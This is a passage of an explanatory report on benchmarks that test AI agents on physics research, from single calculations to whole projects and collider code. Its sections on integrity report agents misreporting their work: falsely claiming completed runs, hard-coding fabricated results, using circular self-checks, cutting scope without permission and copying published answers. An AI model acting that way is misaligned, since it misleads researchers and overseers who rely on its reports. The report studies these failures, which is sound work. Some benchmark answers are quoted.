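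The ranking of the top two agents is also uncertain. On the realistic track, Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that the same agent solved all three problems on which they differed. Opus failed one of the three only because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer, and it solved that problem on the isolated track.

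The gap between these two agents and the other three is too large to be due to chance. The team believes even the weakest agents would do much better if a physicist read their output and asked for corrections, as happens in ordinary use, but did not test this.

These scores are much higher than those on CritPt. According to Sous, GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than 32% on the original version of CritPt. Chandra and colleagues consider their problems more advanced on average than CritPt's, but they base this only on reading through the problems. The high scores are consistent with the audit by Ansari and colleagues.

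### What the agents remembered

Removing web search made little difference to the scores, even though many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from published papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The scores alone don't prove this, because a strong model might derive a missing formula itself, and one run per track may be too few to reveal a modest benefit from searching.

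A problem about string theory gives more direct evidence. It concerns a smooth spacetime that resembles a black hole but has no horizon, and the solver must find the two lowest frequencies at which a certain field can oscillate in it. The prompt names a 2016 paper and sets k = 1, m = 0 and n = 3, but doesn't define these letters. A person would have to look them up in the paper, because an author's choice of letters can't be derived from physics. Astra and Opus both solved the problem without web search.

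Access to the source paper sometimes led agents to wrong answers. On a problem about particles drifting near a pair of vortices, Opus took the starting conditions from a related paper, although the prompt specified different ones. It got the problem right when it couldn't search. Gemini and GLM made a similar mistake when they used five-dimensional formulas. Adapting published work is therefore a reasonable way to write test problems, because an agent that copies from the original gets the wrong answer.

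A more serious concern is that answers may have leaked when contributors used AI, but a leak to one company would not explain why models from two companies did so well. Contamination will be a bigger problem for later models, because the team has put the problems and answers online and a separate paper included a solution to one problem soon after the test. A high score from a model trained after October 2026 will therefore be harder to interpret.

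### When the experts were wrong

Astra initially scored nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans. The team gave it the experts' solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked their work and found subtle errors, and each corrected solution matched Astra's. Karch admitted writing one of the faulty solutions. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, considers this episode the most remarkable part of the story.

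The paper doesn't report how many solutions the experts corrected, but an initial score of nearly 90% suggests about five. If so, the experts' first answers to problems they had written were right about 90% of the time. Chandra and colleagues write that some frontier models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations, and this is probably their best evidence. The comparison is still rough, because the experts might have been more careful if they had been taking a test.

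Unlike the older model that gave in when Schwartz pressed it, Astra rejected a supposedly correct solution that it could see. But without web search, it confidently and wrongly declared two problems impossible, though it solved both when it could search.

The corrections could only help Astra, because the team rechecked only the solutions that disagreed with its answers. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as right. This probably didn't happen often, since Opus also reached the accepted answer, on at least one of the two tracks, for 48 of the 49 problems that Astra solved. Schwartz found that models from different companies can make the same error, but an expert and two models are unlikely to agree on many wrong numbers with several digits.

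### The problem no agent solved

The remaining problem shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The equation must be a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rate of change. It can have at most five terms, with round numbers as coefficients and no derivative above the first, and it must not mention time explicitly. The contributor's answer is

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

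The delay term f(t − 1) makes the rate of change depend on the value one unit of time earlier. D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives. A half-derivative, for example, is an operation that gives the ordinary derivative when applied twice. Since 1/5 and 1/3 are less than 1, these terms technically obey the rule against derivatives above the first, but most people would not expect fractional derivatives or delays in something called a differential equation.

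Drawing the curve from the equation is easy, but finding the equation from the curve is very hard, so the contributor had a large advantage over the solver. Other equations may also fit, and the team would have accepted any that matched the curve closely by eye. The team concedes that the problem might seem unfair, but kept it because physicists often have to infer a process from imprecise data and sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions.

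Astra gave up early, spending 42 cents on this problem, less than on any other. Opus spent $16.72 and also failed. The prompt allowed agents to answer that no such equation existed, which may have encouraged them to stop. In a separate, unscored chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the numbers.

### The limit of the test

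Chandra and colleagues say that solving their problems doesn't require great originality or the ability to construct a new theory, and that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They think physicists are still needed to choose the direction of research, and that many of these problems no longer suit beginners as first research projects.

The result is still strong evidence about the calculations themselves. The agents worked from a single prompt, and the problems span such different specialties that the team doubts any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. TheoPhysEval also records the agents' failures, whereas von Hippel's challenge produced one success on one carefully chosen problem.

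Raju told Kagan-Kans that he does not plan a second version of the test. Contributors had already sent the hardest problems they could, and he thinks the test has reached the limit of well-defined calculations people can do. He could still give the models open research questions, but he doesn't regard that as an evaluation.

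## Whole research projects: FrontierPhysics and Into the Unknown

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the well-posed problems set by Chandra and colleagues, but someone else had already decided what to calculate. Two tests from autumn 2026 leave more of the job to the agent. FrontierPhysics (You and colleagues, November 2026) gives agents the starting point of projects that physicists have already finished, and the best agent passed 27% of its attempts. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) asks agents to write follow-up papers on questions that nobody has answered, and no agent wrote one that met all the conditions.

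### Turning a finished project into a task

FrontierPhysics contains 56 tasks, chosen from 182 that physicists submitted based on their own research. The chosen tasks came from 42 physicists, and each is based on a project that took at least two weeks of work. They cover nine areas of physics. In one task, the AI agent designs a trap for charged atoms. In another, it searches neutrino data for distant sources, and in a third, it works out safe conditions for soldering circuit boards.

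The agent starts with a brief like one a supervisor might give a new group member. The brief states the aim, may suggest questions, and comes with data or software if the project needs them, but it gives no method. A physicist from a related field checks that it doesn't contain anything a competent researcher should know or find out. The agent then searches the literature, plans the work and carries it out. It submits its numerical results in a fixed format, along with a paper written to the standard of a journal article.

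Many earlier tests gave the agent more of the plan. Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*, divided 100 published articles into subtasks, which showed the agent what steps the research involved. Their best system, which used the older model GPT-5.4, scored 51 out of 100. That score includes partial credit for completed subtasks, whereas FrontierPhysics gives no credit for a project with a wrong result.

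### The critical point of a chain of atoms

One FrontierPhysics task is about a row of strontium atoms in a laser beam. The laser can excite an atom into a Rydberg state, in which its outer electron is very far from the nucleus. Two neighbouring Rydberg atoms interact so strongly that exciting one largely prevents the laser from exciting the other, an effect called blockade. Physicists can adjust the detuning, the difference between the laser's frequency and the frequency that would excite a lone atom. The chain is disordered at some detunings, while at others every second atom is excited. The agent must find the critical detuning, where a very long chain switches from one arrangement to the other.

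The agent gets a one-page brief and a simulated version of the apparatus, which holds at most three atoms. The agent has to take measurements on this device, use them to build a mathematical model of the chain, and run the model for much longer chains. The interaction between neighbours is not strong enough to rule out double excitations completely, so the usual simplified equations need a correction.

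Even the longer chains have only about 30 atoms, so the change is gradual. The agent therefore has to work out the critical point from how the order in the middle of the chain varies with the chain's length. The brief defines this order by comparing how often the two central atoms are excited. The order is 1 if one atom is always excited and the other never is, and 0 if both are excited equally often.

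Theory predicts that at the critical detuning, the order multiplied by a certain factor is the same for every length. If the agent plots this product against the detuning, the curves for two different lengths should cross near the critical point. The usual factor is L^(1/8), where L is the length, but it ignores the ends of the chain, which affect the order all the way to the middle. The factor that takes them into account is

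sin(π/(L + 2))^(−1/8)

With this factor, the order at the critical point should be about 4.6% stronger for L = 7 than for L = 11, compared with 5.8% with the usual factor. This small difference moves the point where the curves cross, which changes the answer.

A program compares the agent's critical detuning with the physicist's value. It also checks several intermediate results, including the exponent 1/8, the effect of the chain's ends, and the order in chains of 21 and 27 atoms at a given detuning. An AI judge then marks the paper against the physicist's rubric, which covers how the agent builds the model, extrapolates to long chains and uses the literature.

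GPT-6 Astra failed all three of its attempts at this task. It took more measurements than would be practical in a real experiment, did not calibrate the device and misunderstood the effect of the ends. The grading relied partly on whether certain words appeared in certain sections, and the brief was unclear about what the agent could assume because of the blockade, but the reviewers concluded that these faults did not change the outcome.

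### How FrontierPhysics scores an attempt

Some rubric criteria are essential and are marked pass or fail. The judge marks the others 0, 1 or 2, and the task's author gives each of these a weight from 1 to 10. If the paper fails any numerical check or essential criterion, the attempt scores zero. Otherwise the score is the weighted average of the 0–2 marks, as a percentage of the maximum.

Suppose a paper passes all the checks and essential criteria, and the rubric has two other criteria with weights 6 and 4. The judge gives full marks for the first and half marks for the second. The score is

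(6 × 2 + 4 × 1) / (6 × 2 + 4 × 2) × 100 = 16/20 × 100 = 80

If one of the numbers were wrong, the same paper would score zero.

The leaderboard ranks agents by how often they pass, regardless of quality score, but the choice makes little difference here. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its attempts, and its average score over all attempts, counting failures as zero, was 26.0. Its passing papers therefore averaged about 95 out of 100, which means the judge deducted few points once a paper had passed the numerical checks and essential criteria.

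### The results

You et al. tested 22 models. Each model attempted every task three times, making 168 attempts per model. The table shows some of the results at the highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Right numbers | Passed overall | Tasks passed at least once (of 56) | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 25 | $26.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 17 | $26.91 |
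| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 17 | $5.33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 12 | $32.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% | 10 | $56.77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 10 | $8.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% | 7 | $10.35 |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 39. The gap could easily be chance, because three attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Allowing for that, the 95% confidence intervals for the pass rates are about 18–37% for Opus and 14–34% for Astra.

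Some models' scores are surprising given their results elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 87% on the corrected version of CritPt, and Claude Fable 5.1 calculated the nine-loop amplitude with almost no help. In both cases, somebody had stated exactly what to compute. But newer models are improving quickly on whole projects. Claude Opus 5.5 passed almost three times as often as Claude Opus 5, at about half the cost.

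Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 77 attempts, but 31 of these failed only because the paper did not meet an essential criterion. Astra had 27 such failures. In a task on quantum cryptography, which uses the laws of physics to keep messages secret, Astra calculated the results correctly in all three attempts, but its papers did not explain what the results meant for security or why the method was necessary, and they left out important earlier work.

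Other failures of this kind are more debatable. One task asked for a simplified description of electrons in stacked, slightly twisted crystal layers, derived by a general method. Astra passed every numerical test in all three attempts, but it mostly used a special symmetry argument instead of the general method, and two of the attempts failed. All three would have satisfied a user who only needed the numbers.

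### Why the attempts failed

The physicists who wrote the tasks read Astra's attempts and explained what had gone wrong, and the organisers checked these explanations against the agent's files. The review covered only Astra, at its second-highest reasoning setting, because the records of systems that divide work among several agents are hard to follow. An attempt could have more than one kind of fault. Of the 143 attempts marked as failed, 48% lacked rigorous enough reasoning, 34% showed poor physical intuition, 27% had problems with the literature and 26% did not follow the instructions.

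Mistakes in the physics itself were less common. Miao and colleagues, who tested older models, had found that agents often failed because they lacked knowledge of physics. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the change is consistent with how later models handled specialists' problems in many fields.

A typical failure of rigour is circular self-checking, in which the agent tests a result with a method that relies on the same assumption as the result. Suppose an agent has to work out how many photons a lamp emits each second. The detector counts 500, and the agent assumes the detector catches every photon, so it answers 500. To check this, the agent simulates a lamp that emits 500 photons a second and a detector that catches all of them. The simulated detector also counts 500, which matches the data. But if the real detector catches only half the photons, the lamp emits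 1,000, and repeating the simulation won't reveal the error. The agent would have to test the detector separately, for example with a lamp of known brightness.

Astra did something similar in one attempt at a task that used machine learning to predict which designs would perform well. It checked its results with the same model that had produced them. In a task about how polymers scatter radiation, it kept a wrong rule for a plus or minus sign and adjusted other parameters instead. The paper claimed the result had been validated, although its own appendix described the unsolved problem. Schwartz had caught an older Claude model adjusting parameters in much the same way, but in that case an expert was watching the work as it happened.

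A check can also be too weak to reveal an error. In another task, Astra had to measure a characteristic distance in how galaxies cluster, left by sound waves in the early universe. Its program reported a precise distance even for data that contained no such signal, so a precise answer from it is not evidence of a signal. Most of the later steps, including the dark energy analysis, were correct in all three attempts.

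Poor intuition usually meant that the agent overlooked something a practitioner would consider obvious. In the soldering task, it did not consider that too much solder can cause short circuits. In a task about metal 3D printing, it recommended unsafe settings as stable. In another, it noticed that the last third of its results was noisy but published them without smoothing. You et al. write that agents often know the relevant fact but don't recognise that it matters in the case at hand.

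### How fair the test is

Under the strict rule, one wrong grading decision can turn a pass into a zero. The reviewers found that nine of Astra's attempts had failed because of a fault in the task or the judge. Correcting them raised the number of passes from 25 to 34, or from 14.9% to 20.2%. The organisers then repaired the tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts, so the published scores already account for most of this. Nine of 143 failures is a much smaller share than in the benchmarks Ansari and colleagues examined, where the test was at fault for nearly all the supposed failures. However, the reviewers here were mostly the people who had written the tasks.

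In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and passed 37 of the 166 Claude Opus 5.5 attempts that the organisers later had regraded. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, 44 passed. Astra's total barely changed, with 25 passes under one judge and 26 under the other. Opus came first under both judges, so the ranking was not the result of the OpenAI judge's bias towards its own company's models.

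To check whether a human physicist would pass, You and colleagues had the judge mark the physicists' own papers or manuscripts for 33 of the tasks. These scored 96.2% on average, which is reassuring but not surprising, since the physicists wrote the rubrics with their own work in mind. The average also leaves out the essential criteria, which applied to the human papers on 19 tasks. On three of those tasks, the paper failed at least one essential criterion and would have scored zero under the rule for agents. The judge may have been wrong, or the physicist may have demanded something that the original paper did not contain.

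Nobody gave the briefs to other physicists under the same conditions, so there is no human pass rate to compare with 27%. Agents had ten hours for each attempt, while the original projects took about 270 days on average. Those days presumably include a lot of time spent on other things, because the contributors report a total of more than 8,000 hours of work, or roughly 140 hours per project if that total covers all 56.

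The ten-hour limit mattered little for the best agents. Half of Astra's attempts took about an hour or less, and half of Opus's about two hours or less. For each agent, only about one attempt in 20 took more than five and a half hours. They usually stopped because they judged the work finished, so a longer limit would help only if they also got better at recognising unfinished work.

The results of 18 projects had already appeared in papers, four of them in *Nature*, and agents could search the literature. Some agents may have remembered or found part of an answer, which would make the scores too high. The reviewers looked for signs that Astra had copied answers from the web or tampered with the tests, but recorded no such case. The scores could also be too low, because contributors tried out agents on their tasks before submitting the final versions and could have written checks designed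 to make agents fail. You and colleagues acknowledge this risk and introduced the reviews partly to catch such checks.

### Fifteen papers that nobody had written

The physicists in FrontierPhysics knew how their projects had turned out, but Lee and colleagues wanted to test agents on research whose outcome nobody knew. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with current or former posts at US national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, to suggest follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet.

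In about half of the projects, the agent has to find a better method, such as a way to reconstruct an unknown function from fewer measurements than existing methods need. The others are more exploratory. An agent might have to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, or where a theory of laser beams in plasma stops agreeing with simulations. Here the agent must first decide which experiment would answer the question. All the experiments run on a computer.

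The agents got a great deal of help. They had the original paper, its code and data, web access and as much time as they wanted. Six of the projects came with eight powerful graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the software restarted it and asked it to review its work, for up to five rounds. The instructions listed every condition the judge would apply.

Lee and colleagues tested four Claude models, two GPT models and three from Chinese companies. Each model wrote 15 papers, for a total of 135. A paper had to pass an integrity check, include all the required material and reach the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up. None of the 135 met all three requirements.

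| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Papers with false claims of completed work (of 15) | Share of the scientists' requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 9 | 52% |
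| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 11 | 44% |

Neither this test nor FrontierPhysics includes Claude Fable 5.2, so both may already understate what the newest models can do.

### Claims of work that agents had not done

The integrity check tests whether a reader can trust the paper, regardless of how interesting its results are. The agent must hand in its code and logs, which the judge uses to trace the paper's numbers back to the runs that produced them. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. In 90 of them, the paper did not match the code or the planned procedure. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. The judge found the crudest kind of fabrication in only two papers, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM 5.3. In both, the agent typed a result into the code and presented it as computed.

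To find out how such papers came about, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. One of these runs is another example of circular self-checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of functions at each of two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check therefore missed the four omitted experiments, and the agent reported that 41 out of 41 were complete. It kept relying on this check in later reviews.

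Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a project on quantum simulation. It had to test its method on four problems with each of two arrangements of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. It checked only one of the arrangements but reported that all eight combinations had passed. For two of the problems, it had never run the other arrangement, because the runs needed a lot of computation and it had argued that the results would be identical to ones it already had. That argument may be right, but the instructions required the runs.

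Agents also checked things that were easy to check. In one run, an agent confirmed that its paper had no typesetting errors, missing references or placeholder text, and reported that every check had passed. More than 300 steps later, it found that a table listed only 17 of the 27 quantities its method used.

An agent can fail the integrity check without trying to deceive anyone or getting the science wrong. In the project on reconstructing functions, Opus 4.8 wrote in its log that it had run every method ten times with different random numbers. It had run one of them, a regular grid of measurements, only once. The false statement was harmless because the grid does not use random numbers, so ten runs would all have given the same result. But a false statement about a run that mattered would look the same, and a reader would have to go through the logs to tell the difference.

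The newer models falsely claimed to have completed work far less often. The judge found such claims in 11 of the 15 papers by Claude Opus 5, but in only two by Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6 Astra. In FrontierPhysics, the reviewers likewise noted fabricated evidence in only two of Astra's 168 attempts. The best agents more often write an honest paper that does not achieve what the scientist asked for.

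In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues read, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and went ahead without fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a way to predict the forces between atoms. It noted that its method needed more data than the target allowed and did worse than the existing method on all three additional metals, but it wrote the paper around these results instead of revising the method. In 21 runs, the agent reduced the size of the project without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments. A human researcher might make the same choices, but would usually discuss them with a supervisor first.

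Giving the agents more time would probably not have solved this. They had no time limit, and an agent's longer runs did not produce better papers than its shorter ones.

### What a score of zero out of 135 means

The papers were better than this result suggests, because missing a single requirement is enough to fail. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the scientists' requirements. If a project had 20 requirements and an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the requirements in each set, four of Astra's 15 papers reached the scientist's standard for success, as did three each by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

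Some of the requirements are also about record-keeping. All but seven of the 135 papers lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a separate log for each run. Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and rubrics from the scientists' ideas. The scientists made 112 changes and approved the result, but it may be longer and more bureaucratic than what they would have written themselves. However, 83 papers also missed the scientific targets, so missing records don't explain all the failures.

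Unlike in FrontierPhysics, nobody knows whether all of those targets are achievable, because nobody has done the research. In the project on reconstructing functions, for example, the strongest outcome requires the new method to match its rivals with half the measurements on at least four of five test functions. If no such method exists, even a perfect researcher will miss that target. Lee and colleagues say they do not object to negative findings, only to agents that stop pursuing the goal too early. But it is hard to know what counts as too early, and no human researchers attempted the projects for comparison.

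The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also had the best results. Lee and colleagues tested its reliability by sending scientists three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without saying which model had written which. Astra's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had met its goal. These papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none fully met a scientist's standard. The agreement is therefore mainly evidence that Astra can recognise failure, and weaker evidence of how it would judge a successful paper or one of its own.

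Astra was a poorer judge of scientific quality. The rubrics covered about three-quarters of the scientists' criticisms of a paper's quality and impact, and Astra agreed with the scientists on those 64% of the time. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Astra had rated the same discussion as substantive because the paper compared its method with many others.

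## Writing research code and analysing data

Agents still fail at most whole projects, but four of the physicists interviewed for APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026) said they regularly use AI to write code. Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoc at Virginia Tech who works on quantum simulations, said a coding task of four or five hours can become a 10- to 15-minute conversation with a chatbot. He was estimating from memory rather than timing the same task both ways, and it is unclear whether the shorter time includes testing the code.

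David Shih, a particle physicist at Rutgers University, handed more of the work to an AI. He wanted a machine-learning system that could simplify formulas in his field, which can have hundreds of terms that reduce to something short. The system learned from simple equations that had been deliberately scrambled, much as one might learn to solve a Rubik's Cube by watching scrambles in reverse. According to Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*, Claude Code wrote the code, ran the experiments, made the plots and helped write the paper under Shih's supervision.

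Shih reports that the method simplified nearly all the equations it was tested on. That result was measured, but the claim that Claude wrote and tested code faster than a person is only an impression, since nobody did the project without Claude. Claude also made mistakes, and sometimes repeated them, so Shih had to check its work carefully.

### Reproducing a search for new particles

Shih and four colleagues have also measured how well agents write this kind of code. In *Collider-Bench*, Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce parts of published searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at CERN.

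Physicists call each recorded collision an event. In a search for a new particle, they first choose selection rules, or cuts, that keep the events most likely to contain it. They then simulate collisions that produce the particle to estimate how many of these signal events should pass the cuts. They also estimate the background, the number of events from known processes that should pass the same cuts. Finally, they use a statistical fit to compare the observed counts with the background alone and with the background plus a signal.

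Collider-Bench covers only the cuts and the signal simulation. In one task, the agent must predict how many events a search should contain if gluinos exist. Gluinos are hypothetical heavy partners of gluons, and this task assumes they have nearly 1,900 times the mass of a proton. The agent reads the paper, then uses one program to generate the collisions, another to turn the outgoing quarks and gluons into jets, and a third to simulate the detector. It then writes its own code to apply the cuts, and sorts the surviving events into four ranges, or bins.

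Outside researchers who want to use an old search to test a new theory first have to show that their code reproduces a result from the original paper. Faroughy and colleagues consider this the hardest step, because the public software only approximates the experiment's internal tools and the paper leaves out details.

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt complete measurements on real data. However, they describe these as single-run demonstrations, which can't show how often an agent would succeed.

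### How the agents scored

The test has ten tasks from four searches by CMS, one of the LHC's large experiments. Each agent attempted every task three times, with up to two and a half hours per attempt. The error in a prediction is

d = √(sum of squared differences) / √(sum of squared published counts)

Suppose the published counts in three bins are 6, 3 and 2, and the agent predicts 8, 4 and 2. The differences are 2, 1 and 0, so the error is √5/√49, or 0.32. An agent that predicts zero everywhere gets an error of 1, and so does one that predicts double the published count in every bin.

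An attempt passes if its error is below 0.33, the largest error when a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks. The table shows the number of tasks on which each agent's average error was below that threshold. The second column compares only how events are distributed among the bins, not their total number.

| Agent | Tasks below 0.33 (of 10) | Tasks below 0.33, distribution only | Average cost | Average time |
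|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3 | 7 | $10.71 | 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 2 | 7 | $14.21 | 40 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 1 | 5 | $7.63 | 66 min |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 0 | 5 | $3.66 | 52 min |
| DeepSeek-V4 in ForgeCode | 0 | 4 | $0.89 | 102 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 0 | 0 | $1.09 | 18 min |

Faroughy and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised agent reliably matches a supervised one, and that the bottleneck is often scientific judgement. In the supervised attempts, the model still wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were plausible and settled questions such as which production rate to use.

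But the physicist also had the advantage of a supervised workflow that included comparing the final counts with the published ones, while the agents were told not to take those values from the paper. A mismatch would have revealed that there was an error to look for. Part of the gap may therefore come from having the answer, and it's impossible to tell from this test how much. All six models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

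### Wrong totals and invented results

The most common problem was with the total number of signal events the search should find. The agent predicts this by multiplying the size of the dataset by the rate at which collisions produce the particle, the probability that the particle decays in the relevant way, and the fraction of simulated events that survive the cuts. For example, if the dataset should contain 72 signal events before any cuts and 20% of the simulated ones survive, the search should find about 14.

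Some agents looked up the production rate for the wrong process or the wrong particle mass. Others calculated the rate correctly but did not apply it to the final counts. Either mistake multiplies every bin by the same factor, so a graph of the result still has the right shape. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 got the shape of the distribution almost exactly right, with an error of 0.04, but its error on the counts averaged 11.3. Its totals must have been about 12 times the correct values, and it scored worse than an empty answer would have.

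In another attempt, Opus 4.7 noticed that its detector simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible. It fixed the problem, but the corrected simulation didn't finish in time, and the submitted numbers came from the faulty version.

A separate AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checked whether the submitted numbers came from a real simulation. It classed 6% of 364 attempts as fabricated, most of them by Haiku 4.5. In typical cases, the agent typed numbers directly into the code as a fallback, or used published values after its own cuts had left no events. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost no such problems, so their errors were mostly genuine mistakes.

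### How working code can give a wrong answer

One cut in these searches shows how easily an honest error can go unnoticed. The search looks for events with an energetic photon and missing momentum, which may mean that an invisible particle has escaped. The cut rejects an event if the photon points within 0.3 radians (about 17°) of the missing momentum or of the opposite direction.

This is because a badly measured photon can make momentum appear to be missing. The missing momentum seems to point the same way as the photon if the detector underestimates the photon's energy, and the opposite way if it overestimates it.

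Suppose an agent's code checks only the first case but runs without an error message. If the angles in the signal events are random, the correct cut removes 19% of the events and the faulty one removes 9.5%. Out of 1,000 events, about 905 survive instead of 809, so the prediction is 12% too high. If everything else is right and all the bins are affected equally, the error on Collider-Bench is 0.12, and the attempt passes.

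The mistake could do more damage in a real search, because the faulty code lets in background that the cut was meant to remove. Suppose the correct analysis expects 10 background events, and the faulty code admits 8 more with overestimated photons. A physicist who runs this code on real data but uses the background estimate from the original paper will find 18 events instead of the expected 10, and may mistake the excess for a sign of a new particle.

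Simulating more events does not help, since it only makes the wrong number more precise. These checks would catch the mistake:

- **A made-up event.** The physicist feeds the code an event in which the photon points exactly opposite the missing momentum. The code should reject it.
- **A plot of the angle after the cut.** There should be no events near 0° or 180°. The faulty code leaves some near 180°.
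- **A cutflow table.** This lists how many events survive each cut. Compared with a published table or an independent program, it would show that this cut removes too few.
- **A control region.** This is a set of events in which physicists expect almost no signal. If the cut also applies there, the extra background makes the observed count higher than predicted.

The made-up event has to be based on the paper's wording. If an agent bases its tests on its own code instead, it may test only the direction it remembered, and the faulty program will pass. Reviewers found the same circular self-checking in GPT-6 Astra's work on whole projects.

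### Replicating astrophysics papers

Agents had similar trouble in astrophysics, where most research consists of analysing existing data or running simulations. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 published papers into 111 tasks, most of which were written by an author of the paper. An agent gets the paper's data and its text with the key results removed, and must reproduce those results to within a tolerance the authors set.

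The tasks would take an expert anywhere from a few minutes to several weeks. One of the easiest is to count the stars in a catalogue that have a measured speed, a reliable distance, and a position within 250 parsecs of the Sun, measured along the plane of the galaxy. The answer is 864,268. An agent that uses the straight-line distance instead will leave out stars far above or below the plane, and nothing in the output will look wrong.

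The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22%. It completed 88% of the tasks, so most of its finished answers were wrong. Taking the best of several attempts raised its score to 39%, which suggests that it could do some of the tasks, but not reliably.

Experts who read the records found that agents often gave up early, blaming a lack of computing power or calling a task impossible. The agents also replaced the paper's method with a simpler one, even when the instructions spelled out every step. Ye and colleagues note that a non-expert might not spot such errors. Other failures were technical, such as programs that ran out of time or memory.

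To see how much the models remembered, Ye and colleagues had them guess the answers without running code. The models got fewer than 9% right. Copying was a bigger risk than memory. Some agents scored at least 15 to 20 percentage points higher when the key results were left in the papers, because they copied the numbers instead of calculating them.

ReplicationBench gives agents more instructions than Collider-Bench and grades many kinds of result, so their scores are not comparable. It tested 2025 models in a simple harness without web access, so its 22% score is a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026, though the kinds of error are still relevant.

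### Using a score to find better code

An agent's task is much easier if it can measure how good its code is. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that does this. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to try to raise the score. ERA keeps many versions in a branching tree. It usually develops the most promising ones, but also explores others and can return to earlier versions when a line of changes stops helping. The model can also draw on ideas from published papers.

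One test used measurements of gene activity in single cells. Laboratories take these measurements in slightly different ways, and software has to remove the resulting differences without erasing real biological ones. Aygün and colleagues let ERA improve its programs on one dataset and then tested them on others, containing about 1.7 million cells. This guards against overfitting, in which a program does well only on the data used to tune it. Of 87 programs, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the best published method, partly because it combined two existing methods. That combination first appeared in the 429th version of the code.

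ERA also wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the predictions of many expert teams. But the study was retrospective and used data available on 1 May 2025, while the teams had made their forecasts week by week. If health authorities had corrected earlier figures in the meantime, ERA would have had better data.

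These results are stronger than those from Collider-Bench, but the task is different. ERA can try hundreds of versions because each one gets a score, while a physicist making a new measurement has no correct answer to score against. The choice of score also matters, because a score that counted only the signal events that survive the cuts would be higher for the faulty photon cut than for the correct one.

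It is less clear how much such systems have sped up the discovery of better algorithms overall. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed improvements on seven problems, including training a small language model and playing chess. As of August 2026, none showed a clear acceleration. Since then, OpenAI has lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication, one of the seven problems, from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices.

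### AI researchers test agents on their own work

AI companies also have their researchers' daily work to learn from. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often its agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures:

| Tasks given to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
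|---|---|---|
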